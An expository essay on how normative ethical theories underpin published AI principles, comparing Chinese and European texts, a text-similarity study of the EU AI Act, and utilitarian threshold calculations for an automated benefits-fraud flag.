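# Normative Ethical Theories as the Basis of AI Principles

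## What an ethical theory contributes to a set of AI principles

AI principles are short general norms, such as fairness or transparency, that governments, companies and professional bodies publish to guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these documents share a vocabulary, but their writers do not always agree on what makes an action right, and many leave their view unstated. Such views belong to normative ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how people ought to act and why, rather than what they in fact believe about right and wrong. A normative ethical theory is a general account of what makes actions, rules or characters right or wrong.

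An ethical theory is applied to an AI system in two steps. A drafter derives principles from the theory, then derives from each principle a set of requirements, which are the specific things a developer, user or state must or must not do to satisfy it. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, described the lower part of this chain as a hierarchy of values, norms and design requirements. A designer working down the hierarchy can state which value each requirement serves. Working back up is harder, because the designer has to defend the claim that meeting a given requirement in a given setting counts as respecting that value.

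The upward claim is the one that needs an ethical theory. Whether equal error rates across two groups count as fairness depends on what fairness is for, and engineering detail cannot settle that. A theory also gives the drafter a way to decide when two principles conflict. But it leaves some questions open. Dignum points out that a consequentialist still has to learn what a society counts as the best outcome, which might be wealth, health or sustainability.

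### The theories and traditions

Consequentialist theories judge actions by their outcomes alone. Utilitarianism is a consequentialist theory that seeks the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as the classic utilitarians. Utilitarians add up gains and losses across people (aggregation), so large gains to some can outweigh losses to others.

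According to deontological theories, people must do some acts and must not do others, even when breaking the rule would do more good. The most familiar deontologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), hold that no effects, however good, can justify certain choices. Such a limit is called a constraint. According to McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011), Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally forbidden intentionally killing an innocent person in any circumstances, while other deontologists would allow people to break a constraint to avoid catastrophe.

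Virtue ethics is the family of theories that start from good character and practical wisdom, the trained judgement of what a situation calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) compares the three Western approaches using the case of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will point to the well-being that helping produces, a deontologist to a rule such as treating others as one would wish to be treated, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable.

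Confucian ethics grew out of the teachings of Confucius and later thinkers such as Mencius and Xunzi. Confucians think of a good life as one spent cultivating character within relationships, such as those between parent and child or ruler and subject. Their central terms are *ren* (humaneness), *yi* (appropriateness), *li* (ritual propriety) and *he* (harmony).

Hindu ethics centers on *dharma*, meaning right conduct or duty. Hindu thinkers divide it into duties that everyone has (*sadharana-dharma*), such as truthfulness, and duties that depend on a person's role and context (*vishesha-dharma*).

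Buddhist ethics is part of a path towards ending suffering, which Buddhists trace to craving and ignorance. It gives great weight to the intention behind an act and calls for compassion towards all sentient beings, including animals.

Jain ethics puts *ahimsa*, non-harm to living beings, ahead of every other duty. The other Indian traditions also teach it, but Jains apply it most strictly. Jain philosophers also hold *anekantavada*, the view that reality has many sides and any single statement captures only some of them.

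Sikh ethics goes back to Guru Nanak, who taught in Punjab around 1500 that all people are equal before one God. Sikhs express this belief in *seva*, selfless service, and in the hope of *sarbat da bhala*, the welfare of all.

The Confucian, Hindu, Buddhist, Jain and Sikh traditions each contain debates that have run for centuries. They are also partly religious, with commitments about God, rebirth or liberation that a secular ministry could hardly write into a policy. None of them matches any of the three Western theories closely. Confucian ethics looks like a virtue ethics, and the textbook chapter *Confucian Ethics*, which follows the philosopher David Wong, accepts the label in a broad sense because Confucians describe desirable traits that people can cultivate towards an ideal of personhood. The label is controversial in its narrower Western sense, where it means a theory in which character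 traits explain what makes actions right.

A country's name does not identify a single ethical theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* covers Confucianism, Mohism, Daoism, Legalism and Chinese Buddhism, and the Mohists were the Confucians' great rivals. Some historians call Mozi, the founder of Mohism, the first utilitarian. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* notes that others dispute this, and that people have also found similarities to utilitarianism in the Buddha, Jesus and Aristotle. Aristotle is the usual model of a virtue ethicist, so such similarities do little to show that a thinker was a utilitarian.

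Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) give a more general reason for caution in *Global AI Ethics*. After reviewing more than 800 works of social science, they expect words such as "fairness" and "privacy" to have different meanings in different places. They also reject what the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called the trait list approach, which consists of statements like "the Chinese believe this" and "the Americans believe that". Their Japanese example shows how such lists go wrong. Some scholars attribute Japan's easy acceptance of robot pets to Shinto, in which robots too can have spirits, yet most Japanese families have been rather unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives.

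### One word, several requirements

Suppose a benefits office plans an automated speech-recognition telephone line, and its published principles include the sentence "the system shall be fair". Each year, 90,000 callers speak the majority dialect and 10,000 speak a minority dialect. The supplier offers two versions. Version A recognises the speech of 96 percent of majority-dialect callers and 70 percent of minority-dialect callers, so it fails 3,600 majority callers and 3,000 minority callers a year, or 6,600 in total. Version B recognises the speech of 90 percent and 88 percent, so it fails 9,000 and 1,200, or 10,200 in total.

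A utilitarian drafter compares the total harm each version causes. If a failed call harms every caller equally, the drafter chooses version A, and the choice is fair in the sense that each caller's harm counts once. Choosing B spares minority-dialect callers 1,800 failures and adds 5,400 for the majority, so B is better if a failed call harms a minority-dialect caller more than three times as much as it harms anyone else. That could happen if those callers are poorer and have no other way to claim. Utilitarianism does not always side with the larger group, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misleading. A utilitarian principle would therefore require measuring how much errors harm each group and installing the version that causes the least total harm.

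A deontologist begins with what the office owes each claimant. If people have a right to apply on equal terms, then shutting out 3,000 of them because of how they speak is a wrong that the convenience of other callers cannot offset. Version B is also unacceptable, because 1,200 minority-dialect callers still cannot get through. On this view, the office must have a human operator available for every caller the system fails before either version goes live.

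A virtue ethicist asks what a fair-minded official would do on hearing a caller struggle. The resulting requirements fall mostly on people. The office must train its staff to notice who is dropping out, give them discretion to help, and assign someone to listen to the failed calls. These requirements would be harder to audit than an error rate.

In practice the three drafters might all hire operators, because operators also reduce the total loss. But if operators become expensive enough, the utilitarian will conclude that the money does more good elsewhere, while the deontologist will still hold that the office may not run the line without them. The word "fair" in the published principle does not help decide between these two positions.

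### How AI principles multiplied

Few sets of AI principles existed before 2016. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard study of them, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that by early 2018 a new set seemed to appear every other day. Fjeld noticed the same vocabulary recurring and wondered, "how similar was it really?"

Several teams have counted the principles in AI ethics documents. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents, 88 percent of them released after 2016, and sorted their contents into 11 clusters of principles. Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents and found eight themes. In the largest of these surveys, *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 documents, 64.5 percent of them from 2017 to 2019, and identified 17 principles. The totals of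 11, eight and 17 depend on how finely each team sorted the wording, so they don't measure how far the documents disagree.

Jobin and colleagues found a convergence among the 84 documents they read. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Every other principle appeared in fewer than half, and solidarity appeared in six.

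However, 34 of the 84 documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Only one came from India and none from China, and Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations. The survey therefore found agreement mostly among institutions in rich countries, many of them English-speaking.

The counting method also made the documents look more alike than they were. Jobin and colleagues grouped passages on bias, equality, diversity, access, redress and the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness". A company that wanted cleaner training data and a regulator that wanted a right of appeal would both have added one to the count of 68. The team acknowledged this, reporting that the documents differed on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, which issues and actors it concerned, and how to put it into practice.

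Disagreements about why a principle matters are the most likely to reflect different ethical theories. Most authors who called for transparency presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Others gave legal reasons or hoped to foster trust, and a few linked it to democracy. If reducing harm is the only reason for transparency, an agency may keep a system secret whenever disclosure would do no good. An agency that owes its citizens an explanation as a matter of right can't justify secrecy that way.

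The passages on harm have a similar gap. Some authors wanted AI developers to avoid harm at all costs, while others wanted them to balance risks against benefits. This disagreement resembles the dispute between treating harm as a constraint and aggregating harms and benefits. Those who favored balancing also disagreed about whose benefit to count, such as that of customers, "humanity", the planet or "all sentient creatures". A risk assessment will give a different result for each.

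Philosophy does not explain all of this variation. On transparency, private firms tended to propose technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits. Firms also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. An issuer's interests and habits can explain these patterns as well as any theory can. Identifying which theory a particular text rests on requires a closer reading of its reasons than a survey of this size allows.

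### Law, official guidance and voluntary statements

The force of a statement about fairness depends on who issued it and what happens to someone who ignores it. Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, comes from a legislature or another body with the power to make law, and courts or regulators can enforce it. Official guidance comes from a public body and carries no legal penalty. Examples are the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which states adopted in 2021. Voluntary statements are commitments that companies, professional associations or campaign groups make in their own name, such as the AI principles of Google or Telefónica.

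Lawyers call guidance and voluntary statements "soft law", a term Ienca and Vayena (2020) used in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, their review of such texts for the Council of Europe. Nearly all the documents in the surveys are soft law, and Corrêa and colleagues put the share at 98 percent of their 200 documents. Labels on official texts can make them seem binding when they are not. For example, the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which the non-profit AlgorithmWatch compiled, tags the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 as "government" but classes them as a recommendation.

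Legal status affects how much a drafter has to spell out. A judge or inspector can only enforce a requirement, so the drafter of a law must say what fairness consists in or leave the courts to work it out. A company can publish the word "fairness" without defining it and settle its meaning internally, case by case. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed, 24 addressed only people connected to the issuer, such as its members or employees. Legal status also affects whether a constraint is binding. If a firm promises never to build a certain kind of system but can amend the promise when keeping it becomes more burdensome, the promise works as a policy that the firm weighs against its other aims, even if it is worded as an absolute.

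### The order of the work

Someone who drafts or judges a set of principles has five tasks, each of which depends on the one before. First, a reviewer has to identify the theory behind the text, and a drafter has to choose one or admit to combining several. Second, the drafter derives the principles from the theory, which is slower than copying them from an earlier list but leaves a record of what each word was supposed to mean. Third, the principles have to be tested on a particular system, because two readings of "fair" can look identical until someone has to choose which of two versions to buy. Fourth, some of the people the principles will govern are likely to object to the theory itself, and the drafter needs a way of dealing with the disagreement that does more than make the wording vaguer. Finally, the requirements have to be built into systems by engineers and officials, who may never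 have seen the earlier arguments and will work from whatever the drafter wrote down.

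## How to tell which theory a document rests on

A document's preamble, exceptions and provisions on complaints are better evidence of the theory behind it than its headline list of values, which reveals little.

### Five questions for a reader

1. What does the grounding clause appeal to? This is the passage in which the drafters say where their principles come from. An appeal to dignity or fundamental rights points towards deontology, and an appeal to public welfare or economic benefit towards consequentialism. An appeal to the integrity of good engineers suggests virtue ethics. Many drafters name both a goal and a condition, such as increasing welfare while respecting rights, and then only the fourth question will show which of the two gives way.

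2. Are the verbs absolute or aspirational? "Must", "shall" and "prohibit" introduce requirements that a system either meets or fails. "Promote", "strive" and "improve" introduce goals that people reach by degrees. A deontologist needs verbs like "must" to state a constraint. But a utilitarian may also write a flat "must", on the ground that people keep simple rules more reliably, and lawyers write "shall" whatever their moral views.

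3. Who is protected, individuals or a community? Some drafters protect persons who can each make a claim. Others aim to improve the condition of a region, an industry or a nation. Utilitarians fall in between, because they aggregate. Protection for "all sentient creatures" could come from a utilitarian, a Buddhist or a Jain.

4. What may override a principle? The reader should search for "unless", "where feasible", "proportionate" and "national security". Suppose the benefits office promised that every caller will reach a human operator "unless the cost is disproportionate". With those last five words the promise becomes one consideration to weigh against others. If nothing short of an emergency can set the principle aside, the drafters have written a constraint. This question separates utilitarians from deontologists better than the other four do, because each side can borrow the other's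 vocabulary until welfare and rights conflict.

5. Who judges compliance? When a person can take a complaint to a court or regulator, the drafters are treating the principle as something owed to that person. An agency that audits total harm fits a utilitarian scheme. Reliance on the developer's own conscience fits virtue ethics or Confucian self-cultivation, though it also suits a company that would rather not have an inspector.

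The answers often support different theories, which means the document combines them. A reviewer should record each answer next to the sentence that supports it, quoted in the original language if possible.

### Chinese and European principles compared

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the principles that a Chinese government expert committee issued in 2019 with the guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group. The comparison contains an answer to each of the five questions. The paper traces the European text to Enlightenment ideas of individual freedom and equal rights, and the Chinese text to Confucian ideas of virtuous government and a harmonious society.

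Fung and Etienne noted that the verbs differ. The Europeans write that AI development "must" be fair, while the Chinese drafters ask developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The Europeans require transparent processes, and the Chinese ask for continuous improvement in transparency. The Europeans single out demographic groups for protection by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese write about upgrading industries and narrowing the gaps between regions. Fung and Etienne held that European rules guard personal data against both the state and firms, while Chinese rules guard it only against firms and malicious actors, so the state keeps full access. Under the European principles, people can contest a decision and seek redress, whereas the Chinese committee relies more on the "self-discipline" of those who build and use AI.

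Fung and Etienne concluded that the European principles are mostly deontological and consist mainly of prohibitions. They found that the Chinese principles combine some strict prohibitions, some goals that can be met to different degrees, and some language of virtue.

The quotations come from an English version, China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A second translation, DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), differs on several of the verbs at issue. Checking both against the committee's own text, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), settles which is closer.

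| Subject | Chinese original, rendered literally | DigiChina | China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | eliminate | "eliminate" | "eliminated as much as possible" |
| Transparency | continuously improve | "continuously improve" | "improved continuously" |
| Theft of personal data | oppose | "combat" | "strictly prohibited" |
| Use of AI for illegal activities | guard against | "prevent" | "strictly prohibited" |
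| Emerging risks | find and resolve promptly | "search for and resolve" | "high vigilance should be maintained" |

China Daily added the phrase "as much as possible". The committee could have used softer wording, as it did in the next clause, where it wrote that AI should "strive" to close the digital divide. In the clause on bias it wrote simply "eliminate", though it added that this should happen by continuously raising the level of technology, which implies a gradual process. China Daily made two other clauses stricter than the original. The word "vigilance", which Fung and Etienne cited as virtue language, has no counterpart in the Chinese sentence, although "self-discipline" does.

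Their contrast on transparency still holds after this check, but their contrast between "must" and "as much as possible" does not. Their overall verdict that the Chinese text is mixed also holds, since the committee flatly prohibits the abuse and malicious use of AI.

The other two contrasts also need correcting. The regions and industries come from a separate clause on inclusivity. The fairness clause covers stakeholders' rights, equal opportunity and discrimination, much as a European text would, but doesn't list demographic groups. The privacy clause contains no exemption for the state, so Fung and Etienne were describing Chinese practice more than the wording of the principle. The wording does leave room for that practice, because the committee condemns "illegal" collection of personal information, which excludes whatever the law allows officials to collect. Readers will miss this override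 if they look only for a stated exception.

### Measuring the similarity of texts

Each of the five answers depends partly on the reader's judgement. In *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) tried a computational method, measuring how close the European Union's AI Act is in meaning to each of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entries on virtue ethics, deontological ethics and consequentialism.

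They first edited the entries by hand under twelve rules, deleting proper nouns, references to religion and comparisons with rival theories to reduce the overlap between the three. This left 148 sentences on virtue ethics, 177 on deontology and 280 on consequentialism. They split the unedited Act into the preamble, where the legislators state their reasons (883 sentences), and the provisions, which set the legal rules (1,652 sentences).

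They then ran every sentence through eight sentence encoders. A sentence encoder is a language model that converts a sentence into a vector, here a list of 384 or 768 numbers, in such a way that sentences with related meanings receive vectors pointing in similar directions. To get one vector for a whole document, Albayrakoglu and Aydin averaged the vectors of its sentences. The average is the document's centroid. For a document *D* with *n* sentences and sentence vectors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it is

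$$c_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The similarity of documents *A* and *B* is the cosine of the angle between their centroids:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{c_A \cdot c_B}{\|c_A\|\,\|c_B\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and document *A* had two sentences, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its centroid would be (0.5, 0.5). If the centroid of document *B* were (1, 0), the numerator would be 0.5 and the lengths about 0.71 and 1, so the similarity would be about 0.71.

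Three of the eight encoders gave these scores:

| Encoder | Part of the Act | Virtue ethics | Deontology | Consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | Preamble | 0.351 | 0.440 | 0.361 |
| SBERT | Provisions | 0.323 | 0.432 | 0.323 |
| MiniLM | Preamble | 0.319 | 0.474 | 0.391 |
| MiniLM | Provisions | 0.296 | 0.458 | 0.357 |
| E5-base | Preamble | 0.926 | 0.940 | 0.927 |
| E5-base | Provisions | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

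The encoders use different scales, and E5-base scores everything above 0.9, so Albayrakoglu and Aydin compared rankings instead of averaging the scores. Deontology ranked first in all eight encoders for both the Act's preamble and its provisions. The preamble was closer to every theory than the provisions were.

Deontology came first in every comparison, but second place was less stable. With centroids, consequentialism came second in all 16 combinations of encoder and part. When Albayrakoglu and Aydin instead averaged the similarities of all pairs of single sentences, virtue ethics came second in 6 of the 16. It came second in 8 when they compared blocks of three sentences, and in 7 with blocks of either five or ten.

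They traced the change to a property of the encyclopedia entries. When an encoder gives every sentence vector a length of 1, the average similarity over sentence pairs equals the centroid similarity multiplied by each document's coherence, meaning how tightly its sentences cluster around a common direction. In SBERT, the preamble's centroid similarity is 0.351 with the virtue ethics entry and 0.361 with the consequentialism entry. Multiplying these by the entries' coherence, 0.602 and 0.572, gives 0.211 and 0.206, which puts virtue ethics ahead. The Act's own coherence multiplies both figures equally, so it doesn't affect the order. The change therefore reflects how closely the virtue ethics entry keeps to one subject and has nothing to do with European law.

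Deontology's lead is firmer, but it may come from legal vocabulary, and the present evidence can't rule this out. Deontologists and the drafters of any statute both write about duties, permissions and prohibitions. Albayrakoglu and Aydin raise this doubt themselves and recommend comparing the Act with a large set of other laws. If a customs code or a fisheries regulation also came out closest to deontology, the result would reflect how lawyers write.

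The choice of theories limits the finding too. Albayrakoglu and Aydin tested only three Western theories, so deontology is the nearest of those three, and a Confucian or Buddhist text might have come closer. Their editing rules would have made such a test difficult because they required deleting every reference to religion. This does little harm to an entry on consequentialism but would remove much of an entry on Sikh or Jain ethics. The three entries also resemble one another far more than any of them resembles the Act. In SBERT, the least similar pair of entries scores 0.765, while the best match between an entry and the Act scores only 0.440.

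Textual similarity also misses evidence needed to answer the fourth question. A single exception can decide whether a principle works as a constraint, but one sentence among 1,652 barely changes the centroid. The wording of a rule also doesn't show how its drafters chose it. Before proposing the Act, the European Commission compared policy options by their expected costs and benefits, as a consequentialist would. The legal scholars whom Albayrakoglu and Aydin review accordingly describe the Act as a hybrid that pursues rights-based aims by managing risk.

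### Explaining a text by its country's culture

Identifying the theory in a document is a separate task from explaining how it got there. Many commentators confuse the two and credit a country's principles to its philosophical heritage. A clear example is *A Comparative Analysis of Ethics in AI* (2022) by Chacko, a captain in the Indian Navy writing at the US Naval War College. The paper compares India's 2018 AI strategy with China's national AI development plan, using UNESCO's recommendation as the standard.

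Chacko found that the Indian strategists dealt with privacy and bias in detail, while the Chinese planners said little about either. Chacko's explanation is partly cultural. In this account, Indian ethics grew out of Hindu scripture, with its stress on *dharma* and its view of the world as one family, while Chinese ethics began with Confucian and Daoist ideas of virtue, which Maoists then subordinated to class interest. Chacko concluded that the Indian strategy covers privacy "because of the foundations that dictate virtue and duty to other human beings".

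The strategy itself offers little support for this. NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, by the Indian government's policy think tank, recommends a data protection framework that protects "human rights and privacy without stifling innovation". This appeals to rights and economic growth, not to *dharma*. According to The Week's *Artificial Intelligence NITI Aayog raises concerns over ethics privacy security* (2018), the strategists reasoned that any plan to promote AI must account for whatever might undermine ethical conduct, privacy or security. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, notes that both of India's 2018 AI roadmaps called for a privacy law, and that a government committee published a draft bill that August.

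Chacko's explanation is also weak because it starts from the finished text and then looks for something in the culture to match it. Readers should test such an explanation by asking whether the same heritage could also have explained the opposite text, and here it could. If the Indian strategists had left privacy out, a commentator might have pointed to a tradition that defines duties by role and family, and so gives less weight to an individual's claim to be left alone. Chacko also describes Confucian and Daoist thought as a kind of virtue ethics. If virtue ethics leads to privacy clauses in India, it should do the same in China, and Chacko has to bring in Maoism to explain why it did not.

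The contrast depends partly on which documents Chacko chose. The Chinese plan of 2017 is a programme for industry, science and defence. Chacko suggested that its silence on bias reflects a belief that a society driven by class interests has none. But the 2019 principles that Fung and Etienne studied tell developers to eliminate bias. The same committee issued ethical norms in 2021, still before Chacko's paper came out. The science ministry's announcement, 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), reports that the committee took account of public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

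Describing a nation by one tradition is the trait list approach that Hagerty and Rubinov reject. Chacko uses Hindu scripture to represent a country that also has Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Buddhist and Jain citizens, and calls the Chinese worldview "self-centered". Fung and Etienne come close to the same mistake when they trace Chinese trust in the state to the Confucian habit of respecting the heads of state and family. But they also report that Japan, which they describe as having a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, has less trust in its government than many European countries.

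Politics often explains as much as philosophy does, and Chacko offers political causes alongside the cultural ones. The campaign group Freedom House scores India, a democracy, 67 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and China, a one-party state, 9. Because the two countries differ in religion, government, wealth and strategic position, we can't tell from comparing them which difference produced a privacy clause. Timing can sometimes help identify the cause. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, analysed policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that the Chinese emphasis on binding legislation grew by 50 percent. Attributing China's earlier preference for soft guidance to Confucianism, a tradition more than two thousand years old, leaves unexplained why that preference weakened within seven years.

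India also has a commercial reason to publish principles that foreign customers recognise, because NITI Aayog wants the country to supply AI to other emerging economies.

Drafters also copy from one another. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) drew on a database of more than 100 AI ethics frameworks and observed that many of them now cite or echo others. The Indian strategists openly proposed to "take a leaf out of UK's playbook" on data ethics and to model the standards of their ethics councils on the charter of OpenAI, an American company. OpenGov Asia reports that NITI Aayog again drew on similar initiatives abroad for India's later principles of responsible AI, while fitting them to Indian law. A reviewer who finds an "Indian" idea in such a text should first check whether the same sentence appears in a British or American one.

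A ministry can copy the word "fairness" from a foreign list of principles, but its officials may still interpret it according to the tradition they grew up with. Younas suggests that people may base fairness on equal rights, Confucian harmony or the Islamic idea of divine justice, and that the word means something different in each case. Fung and Etienne similarly think that people in France and China understand privacy so differently that a shared principle would not produce shared practice.

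This claim is more plausible than Chacko's because it concerns how people interpret a text, not how the text was written. It is also easier to test, since a researcher could give officials in two countries the same sentence and the same disputed case, then compare their rulings and reasons. Younas presents the different routes to fairness as possibilities and does not report a case in which they led to different decisions. Until there is such evidence, a reviewer can cite a document's clauses to show which theory it rests on, but should not attribute that theory to the country's philosophy unless the drafters or the officials who apply the text appeal to that philosophy.

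## Deriving principles from utilitarianism

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham applied the principle of utility to both private conduct and "every measure of government." A measure conforms to the principle when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than diminish it. Bentham called the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is only the sum of its members' interests. An AI strategy therefore cannot be good for a nation unless it is good for at least some of the people in it.

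Later utilitarians usually set a stricter test than Bentham's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classic view is that an act is right only if it produces more net good than any alternative open to the agent. Suppose a tax office buys a chatbot that helps callers slightly. The purchase passes Bentham's test, but it fails the stricter one if spending the same money on clerks would have helped callers more.

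Mill's *Utilitarianism* holds that the happiness that matters is that of everyone concerned. It requires people to be as impartial between their own happiness and that of others as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator", and it extends this standard, as far as possible, to "the whole sentient creation". A developer applying the standard therefore has to count effects on others as well as on customers.

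*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the theory to four claims. Outcomes are what ultimately matter, well-being is the only thing that makes an outcome good, everyone's well-being counts equally, and the value of an outcome is the sum across individuals. If *w*ᵢ(*a*) is the well-being of person *i* after action *a*, the value of the action for *n* people is

$$W(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(a)$$

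An agency rarely knows in advance which outcome it will get. It can list the possible outcomes *s*, estimate how probable each one is, and choose the action with the highest expected value:

$$E[W(a)]=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(a,s)$$

By this formula, a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 50 percent chance of saving 150, because the expected number of lives saved is 100 in the first case and 75 in the second.

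The same chapter describes a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a remedy that has a 1 percent chance of working and otherwise kills the patient. The patient recovers, which is the best possible result, but the decision was still reckless. An agency that installs untested software and happens to harm nobody is reckless in the same way, so a drafter should base requirements on what people could have estimated beforehand.

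### Judging acts and judging rules

An act utilitarian judges each action by its own effects, while a rule utilitarian asks whether the action follows the set of rules that would do the most good if generally accepted. Suppose a clerk at the benefits office wants to skip an identity check for a caller who is obviously genuine. The act utilitarian approves if skipping it helps this caller and hurts nobody. The rule utilitarian asks what would happen if every clerk could skip the check whenever a caller seemed genuine.

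Mill considered both individual acts and classes of acts. He held that actions are right in proportion to the happiness they promote, but also that people should refrain from some acts because acts of that class would be harmful "if practised generally". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* notes that scholars still disagree about whether he was a rule utilitarian.

Most utilitarians judge whether an action is right by the sum of well-being, but do not expect people to calculate that sum before each decision. They recommend following tested rules such as "do not lie", because people who calculate case by case make too many mistakes. Software removes another reason to avoid calculating, lack of time, because a program can compute an estimate for every case almost instantly. Mistakes remain a reason, since one wrong value entered by a programmer will distort every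 later decision.

### The threshold for an automated flag

Suppose the benefits office has a program that estimates the probability *p* that a claim contains an overpayment. When officials flag a claim, they suspend payment and investigate. Let *B* be the benefit of flagging a claim that really is overpaid, compared with leaving it alone, and let *C* be the harm of flagging a claim that is correct. A flag does good with probability *p* and harm with probability 1 − *p*, so flagging is better than doing nothing when

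$$pB-(1-p)C>0$$

Expanding the bracket and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

The office first sets *B* at 900 and *C* at 100, with *C* counting only the staff time that a wrong flag wastes. The threshold is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Officials then interview people whose payments were wrongly suspended and hear about late rent and weeks of worry, which the officials value at a further 200. This raises *C* to 300 and the threshold to 300/1,200, or 0.25.

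The table shows the effect on 10,000 claims, which the program has sorted into three groups.

| Claims | Probability of overpayment | Net result of flagging all, *C* = 100 | Net result of flagging all, *C* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | +150,000 | +90,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | +50,000 | −120,000 |
| 8,500 | 0.02 | −680,000 | −2,346,000 |

In the middle group, 150 flags are right and 850 are wrong. The right flags bring a benefit of 135,000. The wrong ones cost 85,000 in staff time, or 255,000 if the harm to claimants is included. The office should therefore flag 1,500 claims if it counts only staff time and 500 if it also counts that harm, although the program and its accuracy are the same in both cases. A utilitarian has to include the harm, because a claimant's loss counts as much as anyone else's.

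Medical researchers derived the same rule to decide when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the rule to Pauker and Kassirer and writes the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of needless treatment. It reports that the model is not widely used in clinical practice because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. In machine learning, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with a version that divides the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed case.

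Every threshold implies a ratio of harms, even if nobody chose that ratio. A program that flags whatever is more likely than not to be overpaid has a threshold of 0.5, which is correct only if *B* and *C* are equal. With *B* at 900, the office would be treating a wrong flag as three times worse than its own interviews suggest. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking classifiers by accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. A drafter who requires a system to be "95 percent accurate" also gives the two kinds of error equal weight.

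The threshold also depends on the program being calibrated, meaning that about 15 percent of the claims it scores at 0.15 are overpaid. If the true share is 8 percent, flagging those claims does more harm than good even when *C* is 100. The rule also assumes that the office can decide each claim separately. If it has staff for only 300 investigations, it should investigate the 300 highest-scoring claims above the threshold.

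Officials may also disagree about *C*. If they agree only that it lies between 100 and 300, the right threshold is between 0.10 and 0.25. Flores and colleagues developed scores for this situation that average a program's losses over only the plausible range of thresholds. An office can use these scores to choose between two programs before its officials agree on *C*.

In medicine, the patient who risks a treatment's harm usually also stands to benefit from it, so Djulbegovic and colleagues could add a term to the formula for how heavily the patient weighs that harm. A wrongly flagged claimant has no such say, and the benefit of flagging goes to taxpayers, so subtracting *C* from *B* offsets harm to some people against benefit to others.

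### When the total rises and some people lose

Suppose a policy gives 90 people 10 units of well-being each and takes 50 units from each of 10 others. The gains are 900 and the losses 500, so the policy passes with a net gain of 400. Many people would object that ten people lose a great deal so that the rest can gain a little. If losses count double, the total is 900 − 1,000, or −100, and the policy fails. It fails whenever losses weigh more than 1.8 times as much as gains, and we can't determine the right weight by measuring the policy's effects.

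Utilitarians can reply that the objection often depends on treating money as well-being. An extra pound usually adds less to the well-being of someone who already has many, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Suppose the figures are pounds a week and well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If all 100 people start on £100, the gains come to 90 × ln 1.1, about 8.6, and the losses to 10 × ln 2, about 6.9, so the policy still passes. If the gainers start on £200 instead, their gains shrink to about 4.4 and the policy fails. Measuring well-being instead of money therefore rules out many policies that are bad for the poor, without changing the theory. But it does not answer the original example, in which the units were already well-being.

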